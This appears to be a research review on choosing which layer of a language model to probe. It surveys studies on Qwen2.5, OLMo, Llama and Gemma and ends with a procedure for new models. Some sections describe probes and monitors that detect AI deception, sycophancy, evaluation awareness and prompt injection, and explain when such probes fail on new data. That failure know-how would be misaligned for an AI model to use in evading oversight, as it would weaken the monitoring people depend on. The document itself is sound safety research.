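Csordás and colleagues compared two models that Alibaba trained separately, Qwen2.5-1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen2.5-14B with 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map from the small model's activations to the large model's and measured the error relative to the length of the target vector. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. They conclude that the larger model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller one than a model doing new kinds of computation.

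This result fits well with the best layer sitting at a steady share of a model's depth, but it covers only one pair of models, and a concept that accounts for little of the variation would hardly affect the error. However, Wolfram and Schein found that the first 15 to 20 layers of different models tend to match one to one, which suggests that the stretching isn't uniform.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the analysis to four sizes of Qwen2.5. They located the layer where updates switch from working against the residual stream to strengthening it. They also recorded where the logit lens's prediction came close to the final one. One criterion was that the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, fell below half its maximum, and the other was that the top five predicted tokens overlapped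 by more than 0.3.

The table compares their results for the instruction-tuned models with the best layers for truth that Wu and Wei found in the base models. The ranges cover three datasets: everyday sentence completion (HellaSwag), school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (AIME). Layer numbers start at 1.

| Model | Layers | Best layer for truth | Switch to strengthening | Layers left when KL has halved | Layers left when top tokens overlap |
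|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 17–21 | 4–6 | 4 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 18–21 | 2 | 1 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 28–33 | 5–7 | 2 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 44–47 | 3–5 | 2–3 |

The switch comes at 58% to 75% of the depth in all four models, with no clear trend, so Hu and colleagues conclude that its relative depth is stable. The prediction comes close to its final form only a few layers from the end, whether the model has 28 layers or 64. Hu and colleagues describe this as a mild rise in relative depth for larger models, but a roughly fixed distance from the last layer is a simpler description. They also warn that the logit-lens measures are unstable. In one distilled 1.5B model, the KL criterion placed this point at the second layer.

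In all four sizes, truth is most readable within the range of layers for the switch. If this isn't a coincidence, truth may peak where the model stops building features that later words can use and starts refining the current prediction. That would also help explain why the best depth for probes differs between model families, which is so far unexplained. The switch in Llama-3.1-70B is near the middle, and probes in smaller Llama 3 models did best near 50% of the depth, compared with about 70% in Qwen3. However, the evidence comes from only a handful of models, and the range for the switch is three to five layers wide, so some peaks would fall inside it by chance.

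The layer where the switch happens also depends on the text. In all four instruction-tuned models, the switch came three to five layers later on school maths than on sentence completion. Difficulty doesn't explain this, because the switch came earlier on much harder competition problems than on school maths. Csordás and colleagues likewise found no sign that Llama used deeper layers for questions that need more steps.

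There is some disagreement about this last point. Gupta and colleagues found that function words such as "the" reached their final prediction in earlier layers than nouns and verbs, and that the first token of a several-token answer needed more layers than the rest. They measured when one prediction settles, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured which layers later tokens depend on, so both results can hold. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on a relational reasoning task. Models free to change a lot used more layers to combine information on harder cases and reached plausible answers earlier on easy ones. Models that had to keep their general language ability showed only part of this pattern. The best layer found in ordinary pretrained models may therefore change after heavy fine-tuning on a reasoning task.

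### Testing a fixed distance from the output

The sweep of seven Qwen2.5 models tested whether the best layer stays the same distance from the output. Truth was most readable 8 to 10 layers from the end in the models with up to 36 layers, but 16 to 19 layers from the end in the deeper ones. The shallower models are weak evidence for a fixed distance, because a best layer at a fixed fraction of the model's depth would fall in almost the same place in them.

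We can compare the three accounts by fitting a straight line, p = a + bL, to the seven points. A fixed distance from the output requires b = 1, a fixed layer number requires b = 0, and a steady share requires a = 0, with b equal to the share. The least-squares fit has a slope of 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.95, and an intercept of −4.6, which is within two standard errors of zero. This excludes a fixed distance, though not by much, and is compatible with a steady share of about 70%. The slope's excess over 0.70 is mostly due to the 72B model. Without it, the slope is 0.71, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.84.

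The simpler rules rank the same way. Placing the best layer a fixed distance from the output in every model works best at 12.6 layers, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 4.2 layers. Placing it at a fixed share of each model's depth works best at 73%, with a typical error of 3.0 layers.

Using the wrong rule increases error modestly. Someone who learned from the small models to probe nine layers from the end would choose layers 39, 55 and 71 in the three largest models, which is 8, 10 and 7 layers too late. If the error rises evenly from the best layer to the last, this adds about 0.010, 0.013 and 0.008 to 1 − AUROC. For the 72B model, the increase is roughly an eighth of its probe's error with a million labels. The difference might matter for a monitor that has to catch rare events, but it wouldn't for many other uses.

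For other targets, the best layer may still be a fixed distance from the output. Mrykhin and Malykh found that probes for wrong answers in Qwen3 did best 7 to 11 layers from the end, even in a 64-layer model. Whether an answer will be wrong depends on the answer itself, so the position of its signal may depend on the last stage of processing, which takes a similar number of layers in models of every size that Hu and colleagues tested. Truth is a property of a statement the model has already read, so its signal may move with the switch, in proportion to depth. Probing for both truth and wrong answers in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, with the same token and the same questions, would test this. If the conjecture is right, the two peaks will be further apart there than in the 28-layer models.

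## What training does to the best layer

Probes did best near 70% of the depth in Qwen3 but near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Model size doesn't explain the difference, so training is an obvious possible cause. Developers first pretrain a model on ordinary text, then usually tune it to follow instructions. Users may fine-tune it further for their own tasks.

### Pretraining

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed 37 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers. The checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart and cover the first 36,000 steps, or about 3.5% of the 2.2 trillion tokens in the model's full pretraining. The probes read activations averaged over all tokens, at every layer, for four sets of sentence pairs. In this table, onset is the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over the 16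 layers, reaches 0.70.

| Contrast | Example | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Classifier that sees only the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral word | She betrayed / greeted the woman | 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | Excellent / terrible food | 2,000 | 0.976 | 0.80 |
| Moral meaning in context | She lied to protect / humiliate her brother | 5,000 | 0.769 | 0.63 |
| Syntax | She handed the finished / finished the report | 6,000 | 0.774 | 0.59 |

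Contrasts that are easier to detect from single words become readable earlier in training. Reblitz-Richardson therefore warns that the timing can't show whether a model has learned a concept or just the words that signal it.

The third contrast is the most useful for locating a best layer, because the probe's accuracy is well below the maximum and there is good evidence that it detects more than the words themselves. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three kinds of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of the telltale words. At the end of pretraining, the probe was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a classifier given only the words.

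Once this signal appeared, its best layer settled between layers 8 and 10 of the 16 and stayed there until step 36,000. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of sentence levelled off around step 9,000, when the model had seen less than 1% of its pretraining text. The best layer in the finished model was layer 7, with an accuracy of 0.858. The difference between layers 7 and 8 means little, because accuracy at any one layer, measured on 200 pairs, has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points. The best layer seems to have barely moved over the other 99% of pretraining, though this result comes from one small model and one concept.

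The best layer was much less steady in OLMo-3 7B, the larger model in the study. For the single-word moral pairs, it was layer 0 before training, layer 19 about halfway through the main stage of pretraining and layer 10 at the end of that stage, out of 32 layers numbered from 0. Reblitz-Richardson considers these peaks unstable, because many layers score close to 1.0 and a few test sentences can decide which one scores highest. The initial peak at layer 0 is plausible, since layers with random weights can only scramble the word identities in the embeddings.

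Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the in-context moral pairs on the 7B model. That is the most valuable missing comparison here, because it would test the effect of depth during pretraining. If the best layer stays at the same fraction of the model's depth, it should fall between about 17 and 21 in the 32-layer model. If it stays at a fixed distance from the output, it should fall between 24 and 26. If the layer number is fixed, the best layer should still be 8 to 10.

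Accuracy on the single-word moral pairs was already 0.942 at step 4,000 and only 0.953 at step 36,000. To look for changes that accuracy misses, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded the smallest noise level σ at which a probe's accuracy fell below 0.6. This critical noise was higher in late layers than in early ones, and its average over all layers fell from 18.3 to 4.7 after accuracy had levelled off. It looks as if the representation was still changing a lot. However, the measure depends on the size of the activations. With noise ε added, the probe's score becomes

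w·(h + ε) = w·h + w·ε

and the disturbance w·ε has a standard deviation of σ‖w‖. If the activations at a layer were c times longer, a probe with weights w/c would give the same scores, and the same noise would disturb them c times less. The critical noise would be c times higher although the concept was no easier to read.

Activations in OLMo-2 1B are about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same typical size, the average critical noise hardly changed between step 4,000 (13.8) and step 36,000 (15.0). At the last checkpoint, rescaling reduced the advantage of late layers over early ones from about sevenfold to about twofold, and the remaining advantage may come from differences in how the activations spread out. So there is little sign that the concept kept moving between layers after its accuracy levelled off.

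Word identity also becomes readable early in pretraining. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained probes to predict a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. In 25 finished models, the dictionary form was easiest to read in the first three layers and became harder with depth, while linear probes for inflection were usually at least 90% accurate at every layer. In checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia, accuracy on the dictionary form peaked early and then declined slowly, while accuracy on inflection stayed high throughout.

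Li and Subramani conclude that models separate the two kinds of information early and keep them separate. The probes for the dictionary form did little better than probes trained on random labels for each word, so they were mostly memorising which vector goes with which word. This isn't a serious problem for finding where word identity is readable, but the results don't show where concepts that require context are readable.

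### Instruction tuning

The claim that instruction tuning moves the best layer towards the output rests partly on *Detection Without Correction*, which found a late peak in Qwen2.5-7B but had no matched base model for comparison. The location of the peak is also uncertain, because the Hanley and McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.025 for an AUROC of 0.630 on 500 questions, enough to hide the differences between many layers.

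The researchers suggest isolating the effect of tuning by comparing a base model with a tuned version of the same model, such as Llama-3-8B with its instruction-tuned version or Pythia-6.9B with a tuned variant. Li and Subramani included such a Pythia pair in their study. In a test on wrong answers, though, the labels would again differ between the two models.

Nayan and colleagues probed matched base and tuned models for evaluation awareness, and in Gemma 3 the shift went the other way. The tuned version's best layer was earlier than the base version's by 5 layers in the 1B model, 19 in the 4B model and 30 in the 12B model. Turning reasoning on moved the peak almost as far in Qwen3-14B, so the Gemma shifts could come from the way the models process the prompts, or from picking the highest point on a flat curve.

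The gap between model families is weak evidence that instruction tuning moves the best layer towards the output. Odonnat and colleagues probed instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and base Gemma 3 models, so tuning could explain why Qwen3 peaks later. But the Qwen2.5 base models also peak late without tuning, with truth most readable at around 70% of the depth. And when Sadeghi and Becker probed the tuned Gemma-3-12B for truth, the best layer was halfway through, close to where Odonnat and colleagues found it for other tasks in the base model. These comparisons mix different concepts and readouts, but they suggest that the model family affects the best layer more than tuning does.

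Li and Subramani's study has the widest set of matched models, with six base models and their tuned versions. The patterns for dictionary form and inflection were the same in both. This isn't a sensitive test of whether the best layer moves, since one property is easiest to read near the input and the other is almost equally readable everywhere. They also measured how many directions it takes to account for half of the variation in the activations, which is informative about where tuning changes a model:

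| Model | First layer, base / tuned | Middle layer, base / tuned | Last layer, base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 391 / 390 | 1 / 1 | 96 / 244 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 404 / 404 | 310 / 358 | 41 / 111 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 216 / 222 | 8 / 22 | 11 / 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 184 / 184 | 1 / 1 | 9 / 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 373 / 372 | 240 / 215 | 35 / 31 |

Tuning hardly changed the first layer in any model. The last layer changed most in Pythia and OLMo-2, where the number of directions more than doubled, but in Gemma the middle layer did. Wolfram and Schein compared the two versions of Gemma-2-9B and also found the change in the later layers, though only on prompts that test instruction following. A count of directions can't show whether a particular concept has become harder to read.

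The missing experiment is a layer sweep on the base and tuned versions of the same model, using the same prompts and token position, for a concept whose readability peaks clearly inside the network. Repeating Wu and Wei's truth sweep on the tuned versions of Qwen2.5 would measure how far the best layer shifts at seven model sizes.

### Fine-tuning on the probed task

Odonnat and colleagues have the clearest evidence that training can move a peak to the last layer, but it comes from a vision model. They probed the layers of ViT-B, an image classifier with 86 million parameters, before and after fine-tuning it on each of four sets of photographs. Two of the sets are corrupted versions of Cifar10, one with altered contrast and one with added speckle noise. This table shows the accuracy of probes on ViT-B before fine-tuning, from their main comparison, next to the accuracy of the model itself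 after fine-tuning. The "best place" is the one with the highest probe accuracy among eight positions in every layer.

| Dataset | Probe on last layer, before | Probe on best place, before | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 98.3% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Cifar10 | 91.4% | 92.2% | 99.0% |
| Cifar10, altered contrast | 82.2% | 84.2% | 97.2% |
| Cifar10, speckle noise | 60.1% | 70.6% | 89.6% |

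Before fine-tuning, the last layer was almost as accurate as the best place in the model on ordinary photographs, but 10.5 percentage points less accurate on noisy ones. On data unlike the pretraining images, accuracy rose and then fell through the layers before fine-tuning, but rose all the way to the final layers afterward.

The likely reason is that fine-tuning trains a linear classifier on the output of the last layer, along with the layers below it:

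class scores = W·h(L) + b

Here h(L) is the output vector of the last of L layers. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network until this classifier works. A probe that reads the same vector can then do about as well as the model by finding similar weights. This isn't guaranteed for earlier layers. Before fine-tuning, the last layer had learned to separate the categories in the pretraining set, but that training didn't reward it for keeping noisy photographs of cats and lorries apart.

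Odonnat and colleagues cite two effects from research on networks trained for a single task. In neural collapse, the final layers pull the representations of examples in a class towards the class average. In the tunnel effect, later layers compress information that earlier layers have already made linearly separable, which hurts accuracy on unfamiliar data. If these effects also occur in fine-tuned language models, the last layer could become the best place to read the trained label but a worse place to read other concepts.

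Part of the argument does carry over to language models. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to reply "true" or "false" to a statement. The model prefers "true" when

(u(true) − u(false))·h(L) > 0

where u(true) and u(false) are the rows of its output matrix for those words and h(L) is the last layer's vector after the final normalisation. The difference between the rows is itself a linear probe, so if the model answers correctly, truth must be readable at the last layer at the answer token. Refusal in Qwen3-1.7B behaves much like this without any such fine-tuning.

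The argument doesn't apply at other tokens. A model that answers at the end of the prompt doesn't need to have the label ready at the full stop after the statement, where Marks and Tegmark read truth, so the best layer at that token could stay in the middle.

Fine-tuning on text about a concept, without labels, may not change the peak probe accuracy either. Reblitz-Richardson took the step-1,000 checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B and continued training it with LoRA, a method that learns small additions to the weights. Separate versions trained on fables and fairy tales, on repeated rules like "Stealing is wrong", and on Darwin's prose. After 1,000 steps, their best probe accuracies for moral words were 0.740, 0.750 and 0.750, respectively. The model trained on the rules had practically memorised them, but the only clear effect was that its probes were somewhat less robust to noise. After correcting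 for the size of the activations, this difference from the fables version was barely distinguishable from zero. Reblitz-Richardson compares the peak accuracies but not the layers where they occur, so the best layer may still have shifted.

A direct test would probe every layer of a language model before and after fine-tuning on a label, at both the answer token and the last token of the statement. If the explanation from vision is right, only the answer token's peak should reliably move to the last layer.

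### Updates that keep the architecture

An update that leaves the architecture unchanged keeps layer 20 at the same relative depth. If the developer only continued pretraining, and the model was already well past the first few per cent of its training, the OLMo-2 results make it reasonable to assume that the region of good layers has not moved. It is less safe to assume that the exact best layer is the same, as the jumps in OLMo-3 7B show.

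After instruction tuning, a layer well inside a broad plateau will probably still work, but relying on a narrow peak or one of the last few layers is risky. The evidence doesn't support moving the probe later by default. After fine-tuning on labels, the last layer is worth testing at the answer token even if it was poor before. Whether to repeat the whole sweep depends on how much a slightly worse layer would matter.

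A tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so a probe trained on the base model may still work on it, although the best threshold can shift. If the developer instead trains a new model from scratch with the same architecture, the individual dimensions of its activations no longer correspond to the old ones. The old layer is then a reasonable first guess, but the probe needs retraining on the new model's activations.

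## Choosing a layer to probe

Someone building a probe for a new model can pick a layer at a preset fraction of the model's depth, score every layer on the training data, carry over the best layer from a smaller model in the same family, or train a probe that reads all the layers. Using a preset depth needs no extra labels or compute, while the other options need one or both.

### A fixed share of depth

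Odonnat and colleagues suggest probing at 60% of the depth and reading the normalised input to the feed-forward part of the layer. If a(ℓ) is the attention update and f(ℓ) the feed-forward update, this input n(ℓ) and the residual stream h(ℓ) at the end of the layer are

n(ℓ) = norm(h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ))

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

This rule probes n(ℓ), averaged over the tokens of the text, whereas most studies probe h(ℓ). With layers counted from 0, it picks layer 0.6 × (L − 1), rounded down, which is layer 18 in a 32-layer model and layer 47 in an 80-layer one. The table shows the gain in accuracy over probing the residual stream at the last layer, in percentage points, averaged over 24 text-classification tasks. The last column shows the gain from the best combination of layer and place.

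| Model | Residual stream at 60% | Normalised input at 60% | Best place in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

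The normalised input at 60% depth gained 2.44 accuracy points on average, or 86% of the best possible gain. The residual stream at the same depth gained only about 0.5 points. Searching every layer for the best residual stream would have recovered just 39% of the possible gain. The same search over normalised inputs would have recovered 99.8%, which is only about 0.4 points more than always using the normalised input at 60% depth.

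The layer and the place within it have to be chosen together, because changing both always gained more than changing either alone. In all but one model, changing only the layer gained at least as much as changing only the place within the last layer. The normalised input probably beats the residual stream because the probe reads an average over tokens, and token vectors in the residual stream can differ a lot in length. If one token in a 20-token text has a vector ten times longer than the others, it makes up about a third of their total length and dominates the average. Normalising first scales each vector by its own size, so the tokens count about equally. If this is the reason, the advantage should shrink for a probe that reads a single token. Rescaling the residual stream's vectors before averaging them would be an easy way to test this explanation.

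The 86% is probably optimistic for a new task, because Odonnat and colleagues chose 60% after seeing the results on the same 24 tasks. The rule failed to beat the last layer in about one in five combinations of model and task. In Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model than any they tested, 60% of the depth is layer 48, but the best layer for truth is 64. The rule would miss the best layer by 16 layers, the same distance as the last layer.

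Other fixed fractions of model depth have done well on other data. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their layer at about 44% of the depth in each of three models. Averaged over three concepts, its AUROC was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model.

### Sweeping the layers on training data

A sweep replaces the guess with a measurement. A recent procedure comes from Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They probed the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). For each behaviour, they chose the layer as follows:

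1. Collect pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without. In the deception pairs, the assistant begins to state the same fact, but the system prompt describes it as honest in one version and deceptive in the other.
2. Set some of the pairs aside as a test set.
3. Mark the tokens where the behaviour can show, and average the activations over them at every layer. For deception these are only the tokens of the reply, because the system prompt gives away the label.
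4. Split the training pairs into five groups, keeping the two members of a pair together.
5. At each layer, compute the difference of means from four groups and its AUROC on the fifth. Repeat until each group has been the fifth once, then average the five scores.
6. Take the layer with the highest average, or the earliest one if several tie.

This gave layer 12 for deception (average 1.000), layer 20 for high stakes (0.949) and layer 19 for sycophancy (0.940).

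The test set is left out of the sweep because using the same examples to choose the layer and to score it biases the score upwards. If the test set comes from a different source, using that source to choose the layer also means it can no longer show whether the layer works on unfamiliar data. Dong and colleagues picked layers on test data and used them as defaults in later experiments. For deployment, they recommend a separate calibration set, which avoids the problem as long as the final test uses other data.

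The difference of means is a quick way to rank layers, but it may rank them differently from the probe that someone eventually uses. At Sadeghi and Becker's chosen layers, it had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 for truth and sentiment. A direction that corrects for the variation within each class reached 0.96 to 0.98:

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), with τ = tr(Σ) / d

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, I is the identity matrix, d is the number of dimensions, and τ is the average variance per dimension. This probe also needs no training loop, so it is a better default for a sweep. Bajwa and Poesio plotted a logistic-regression curve as a check, but they chose the layer using the difference of means.

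The sweep should also use the same tokens as the final probe. Bajwa and Poesio averaged over tokens when they chose the sycophancy layer, but probes on only the last token detected sycophancy better. The replies in their data followed a template and differed mainly in the final words, so averaging diluted the signal. The best layer for the last token could differ from the one they chose.

The earliest of several tied layers may stop working well if an update to the model shifts the range of good layers. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, so layer 12 is near the edge of that range. Layer 15 or 16 would score at most 0.004 lower and leave more room for a shift. An early layer is preferable mainly when the probe's score is needed before the model finishes its computation.

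Sweeping every layer takes little work compared with collecting labels, because running the model once on each text produces the activations of all layers. Saving one vector per layer for 10,000 texts in Qwen2.5-72B takes 10,000 × 80 × 8,192 numbers, or about 13 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sweeping a coarser grid of layers takes less storage. For most last-token probes in their main experiments, Wu and Wei chose among layers at 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100% of the depth. In their full sweep of Qwen2.5, the best layer for truth was always within five percentage points of one of these depths.

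### Carrying a layer over from a smaller model

Suppose a full sweep of an 80-layer model would take too much compute, but a 32-layer model from the same family is best probed at layer 20. The share rule, which keeps the best layer at the same fraction of the model's depth, gives layer (20 / 32) × 80 = 50 for the larger model. The distance rule, which keeps it the same number of layers from the end, gives layer 80 − (32 − 20) = 68.

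Wu and Wei report the best layer for truth in each of seven Qwen2.5 models, which gives 21 pairs where a smaller model can be used to predict the best layer of a larger one. When the larger model is the 14B or 32B, the share rule comes closer in eight of nine pairs. When it is the 72B, the distance rule comes closer in five of six, and the share rule misses by up to 13 layers. Since neither rule is reliable alone, the window should include both predictions.

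In all 21 cases, the best layer lies between an eighth of the depth before the share prediction and three layers after the distance prediction. For the 80-layer model, this window runs from layer 40 to layer 71, which takes 16 probes if we test every second layer. We fitted the margins to these same Qwen2.5 results and made them about as narrow as the results allow, so the window may well be too narrow for another model family or concept.

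The best layer may not sit at the same fraction of depth in models of different sizes. For high-stakes situations, Bajwa and Poesio found layer 20 of 32 best in the 8B model. They report that McKenzie and colleagues, using the same source of training data, chose layer 31 of 80 in a 70B model, well outside the window from 40 to 71. The two sweeps used different probes and scores, so this isn't a clean test of transfer, but probes often differ in practice too. For prompt injection, Dong and colleagues found layer 7 of 24 best in Qwen3.5-2B. The same fraction of depth would be about layer 19 in the 27B model and layer 9 in the 9B model, but the best layers were 18 and 2, respectively.

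Because the saved activations already cover every layer, narrowing the sweep saves only storage and some probe fitting. Searching only a window of layers makes sense when the larger model's activations would take up a great deal of storage. Otherwise, the smaller model's best layer is more useful as a check, since a large difference between the two models' best layers may point to a problem with the data or the token position.

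A probe can also carry over, even between models whose activations have different dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map from the activations of one model to those of another on 12,800 neutral texts, with no concept labels. If M maps the new model's activations to the old model's, the old probe w becomes Mᵀw in the new model. Between models from three families, the transferred probes for truth and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the margin by which the target model's own probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.5. If the target's own probe scored 0.97, keeping 85% would give 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.47 = 0.90, which is more than three times as far from a perfect score of 1. A transferred probe is therefore mainly useful as a starting point when there are no labels to train a new one.

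A safety team can also keep the probe on the small model and run the large model's conversations through it. Dong and colleagues did this with a probe on Qwen3-8B, which detected prompt injections in other models' transcripts about as well as probes on those models did. This works for properties of the text, such as whether it contains an attack, but it wouldn't work for properties of the large model, such as whether it is about to answer wrongly.

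### Reading every layer at once

Wu and Wei compared a last-token probe on a single layer with a probe that reads every layer at every token. At each token, the all-layer probe divides each layer's output by its typical size, joins the outputs into one vector, and computes a score. The text's score is the highest running average of these token scores. In Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer probe has 3,584 weights, and the all-layer probe has 28 × 3,584 = 100,352.

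The all-layer probe is larger and needs more labels. In the 32B model, it took 1,356 labels to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error on truth, while the last-token probe took 63. The all-layer probe has the lower error above about 9,100 labels. Wu and Wei had predicted a crossover at 9,300 labels using only the models up to 14B.

The number of labels at which the all-layer probe overtakes the last-token probe depends on the model's size. Among the label counts tested, the all-layer probe first did better at 10,000 labels in the 14B, 32B and 72B models and at about 32,000 in the four smaller ones. With 32 labels, the last-token probe's AUROC was higher by up to 0.28. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's was higher by 0.08 in the 0.5B model and by less than 0.005 in the 32B and 72B models. For a large model, then, reading every layer avoids the risk of choosing a bad layer but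 barely improves on a good one.

The all-layer probe reads more tokens as well as more layers, and another of Wu and Wei's experiments suggests that much of the benefit may come from the tokens. They trained a probe on one layer to weight the last 64 tokens instead of reading only the final one. With 10,000 labels, this lowered the error by 0.046 in the 1.5B model, 0.040 in the 7B model and 0.025 in the 32B model. With the same number of labels, the all-layer probe still did worse than the last-token probe in the two smaller models. The scores come from different test sets, so we can't rank the three probes exactly, but learned token weights look like the best first upgrade when there are several thousand labels. With 100 labels, reading only the final token worked better.

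A more complex probe on the same activations doesn't help. With a million labels, Wu and Wei found that replacing the linear probe with small neural networks barely changed the average AUROC across 13 models.

The all-layer probe needs more storage or computation than the last-token probe, mainly during training. For a 50-token text in the 7B model, it uses 28 × 50 = 1,400 vectors, while the last-token probe uses one. Saving the vectors for 100,000 texts would take about a terabyte for the all-layer probe and 0.7 gigabytes for the last-token probe. Computing the activations during training avoids the storage but requires running the model again on each pass over the data.

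The four ways of choosing compare as follows:

| Way to choose | Cost | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 60%, normalised input | None | 0.4 accuracy points below the best place in the model, on the tasks used to pick 60% (Odonnat and colleagues) |
| Sweep on training data | One run over the labelled texts and one probe per layer for each training split | Little on similar data if there are enough labels; unknown on other data |
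| Carry over by share of depth | A sweep of the smaller model | Up to 13 layers from the best one for truth in Qwen2.5 (from the results of Wu and Wei) |
| Read every layer | Many more labels and activations | Up to 0.28 of AUROC with 32 labels; a gain of up to 0.08 with a million (Wu and Wei) |

### Checking the choice

The most important check is to test the probe on data from another source, because AUROC can fall far more there than it does from choosing a poor layer. Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probes had AUROCs between 0.885 and 0.996 on held-out examples like the training data, but all of them fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on real conversations. The best deception probe on a set of role-playing scenarios scored 0.706, after a perfect score on examples like its training data. Moving a few layers along a plateau typically changes the AUROC by about 0.01, so more varied training data would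 probably help these probes more than a better layer.

If the training data comes from several sources, the sweep can leave out one source at a time instead of random groups of pairs. This favours layers that work across sources. It could prevent failures like the one in the LessWrong experiment on evaluation awareness, where a probe on a late layer dropped almost to chance on a new style of prompt while probes on earlier layers still worked.

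A word-only classifier is also worth running. Wu and Wei keep texts from the same conversation or template together when they split the data, since otherwise the classifier could memorise the template. Telltale words are hard to avoid even in careful data. When Wu and Wei had a language model write over 500,000 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they tracked words that appeared more often on one side as the pairs were written. Even so, the pairs with "never" in just the harmful request outnumbered those with it in just the harmless request by 13,896, and a later editing pass only halved the gap.

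Error bars show whether a test set is large enough to compare layers. One of Bajwa and Poesio's deception tests has 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples. By the Hanley and McNeil formula, an AUROC of 0.95 on that test has a standard error of 0.03, so distinguishing a layer that scores 0.95 from one that scores 0.92 requires a paired comparison. A report of the chosen layer should include the full curve of scores with error bars.

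### The best layer for steering

A layer that is good for reading a concept may be a bad place to change the model's behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio measured both for high-stakes situations. They showed the model a low-stakes conversation, asked it whether the stakes were high, and recorded the probability of "YES" minus the probability of "NO". Then they added the difference-of-means direction to the conversation's tokens at one layer and measured how far the answer moved:

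effect = (steered − low) / (high − low)

"Low" and "high" are the average answers for low-stakes and high-stakes conversations without steering. If these are −0.8 and 0.4, and steering moves the answer to −0.2, the effect is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. Bajwa and Poesio measured this effect at every layer and chose the five neighbouring layers with the largest total.

Steering worked best at layers 6 to 10, but reading worked best at layer 20. For sycophancy, steering also worked best at layers 6 to 10, and reading at layer 19. For deception, the best layers for steering, 11 to 15, included the best layer for reading, 12.

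A probe can read information that has built up over many layers, whereas a steering vector must be added early enough for later layers to use it. In this experiment, the answer depends on attention copying information from the conversation to the final token. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama-3.1-70B hardly affected later tokens. If the 8B model works similarly, changing the conversation's representation at layer 20 is too late to affect the answer much, even though the stakes are easiest to read there.

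The best layers for steering may also depend on whether the goal is to change the model's answer about a conversation or to change what it writes. On real conversations, the strongest steering moved the model's judgement of the stakes by more than the full gap between low and high. But when the model wrote its own replies, another language model's rating of how strongly they showed the behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10.

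Sweeping layers for steering takes more compute than sweeping them for reading. With the 32 layers here, a steering sweep needs 32 steered runs of the model per conversation, one for each layer, while a reading sweep needs a single unsteered run.

### A procedure for a new model

The label counts below come mostly from truth probes on Qwen2.5, so they are rough guides for other concepts and families.

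1. Set aside a test set from a source that the training data don't include, and score a word-only classifier on it. If it does about as well as the probe needs to, improve the data before choosing a layer.
2. With up to about 100 labels, use a fixed layer between 50% and 60% of the depth and a single-layer probe. With 50 examples of each class, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is too large to rank the middle layers. If the probe averages over tokens, read the normalised input to the feed-forward part.
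3. With more labels, run the model once over the training texts and save every layer, or every second layer if storage is short. Score each with the covariance-adjusted difference of means, using cross-validation on the training data and the tokens that the final probe will read. Choose a layer near the middle of those within one standard error of the best.
4. From about 1,000 labels, try learned token weights at that layer. From about 10,000 labels in a model of 14B or more, or 30,000 in a smaller one, train an all-layer probe as well. Compare these on held-back training data.
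5. Score the chosen probe once on the test set. If it does much worse there than in cross-validation, add training data from other sources and repeat the sweep, then use a fresh test set for the final score.
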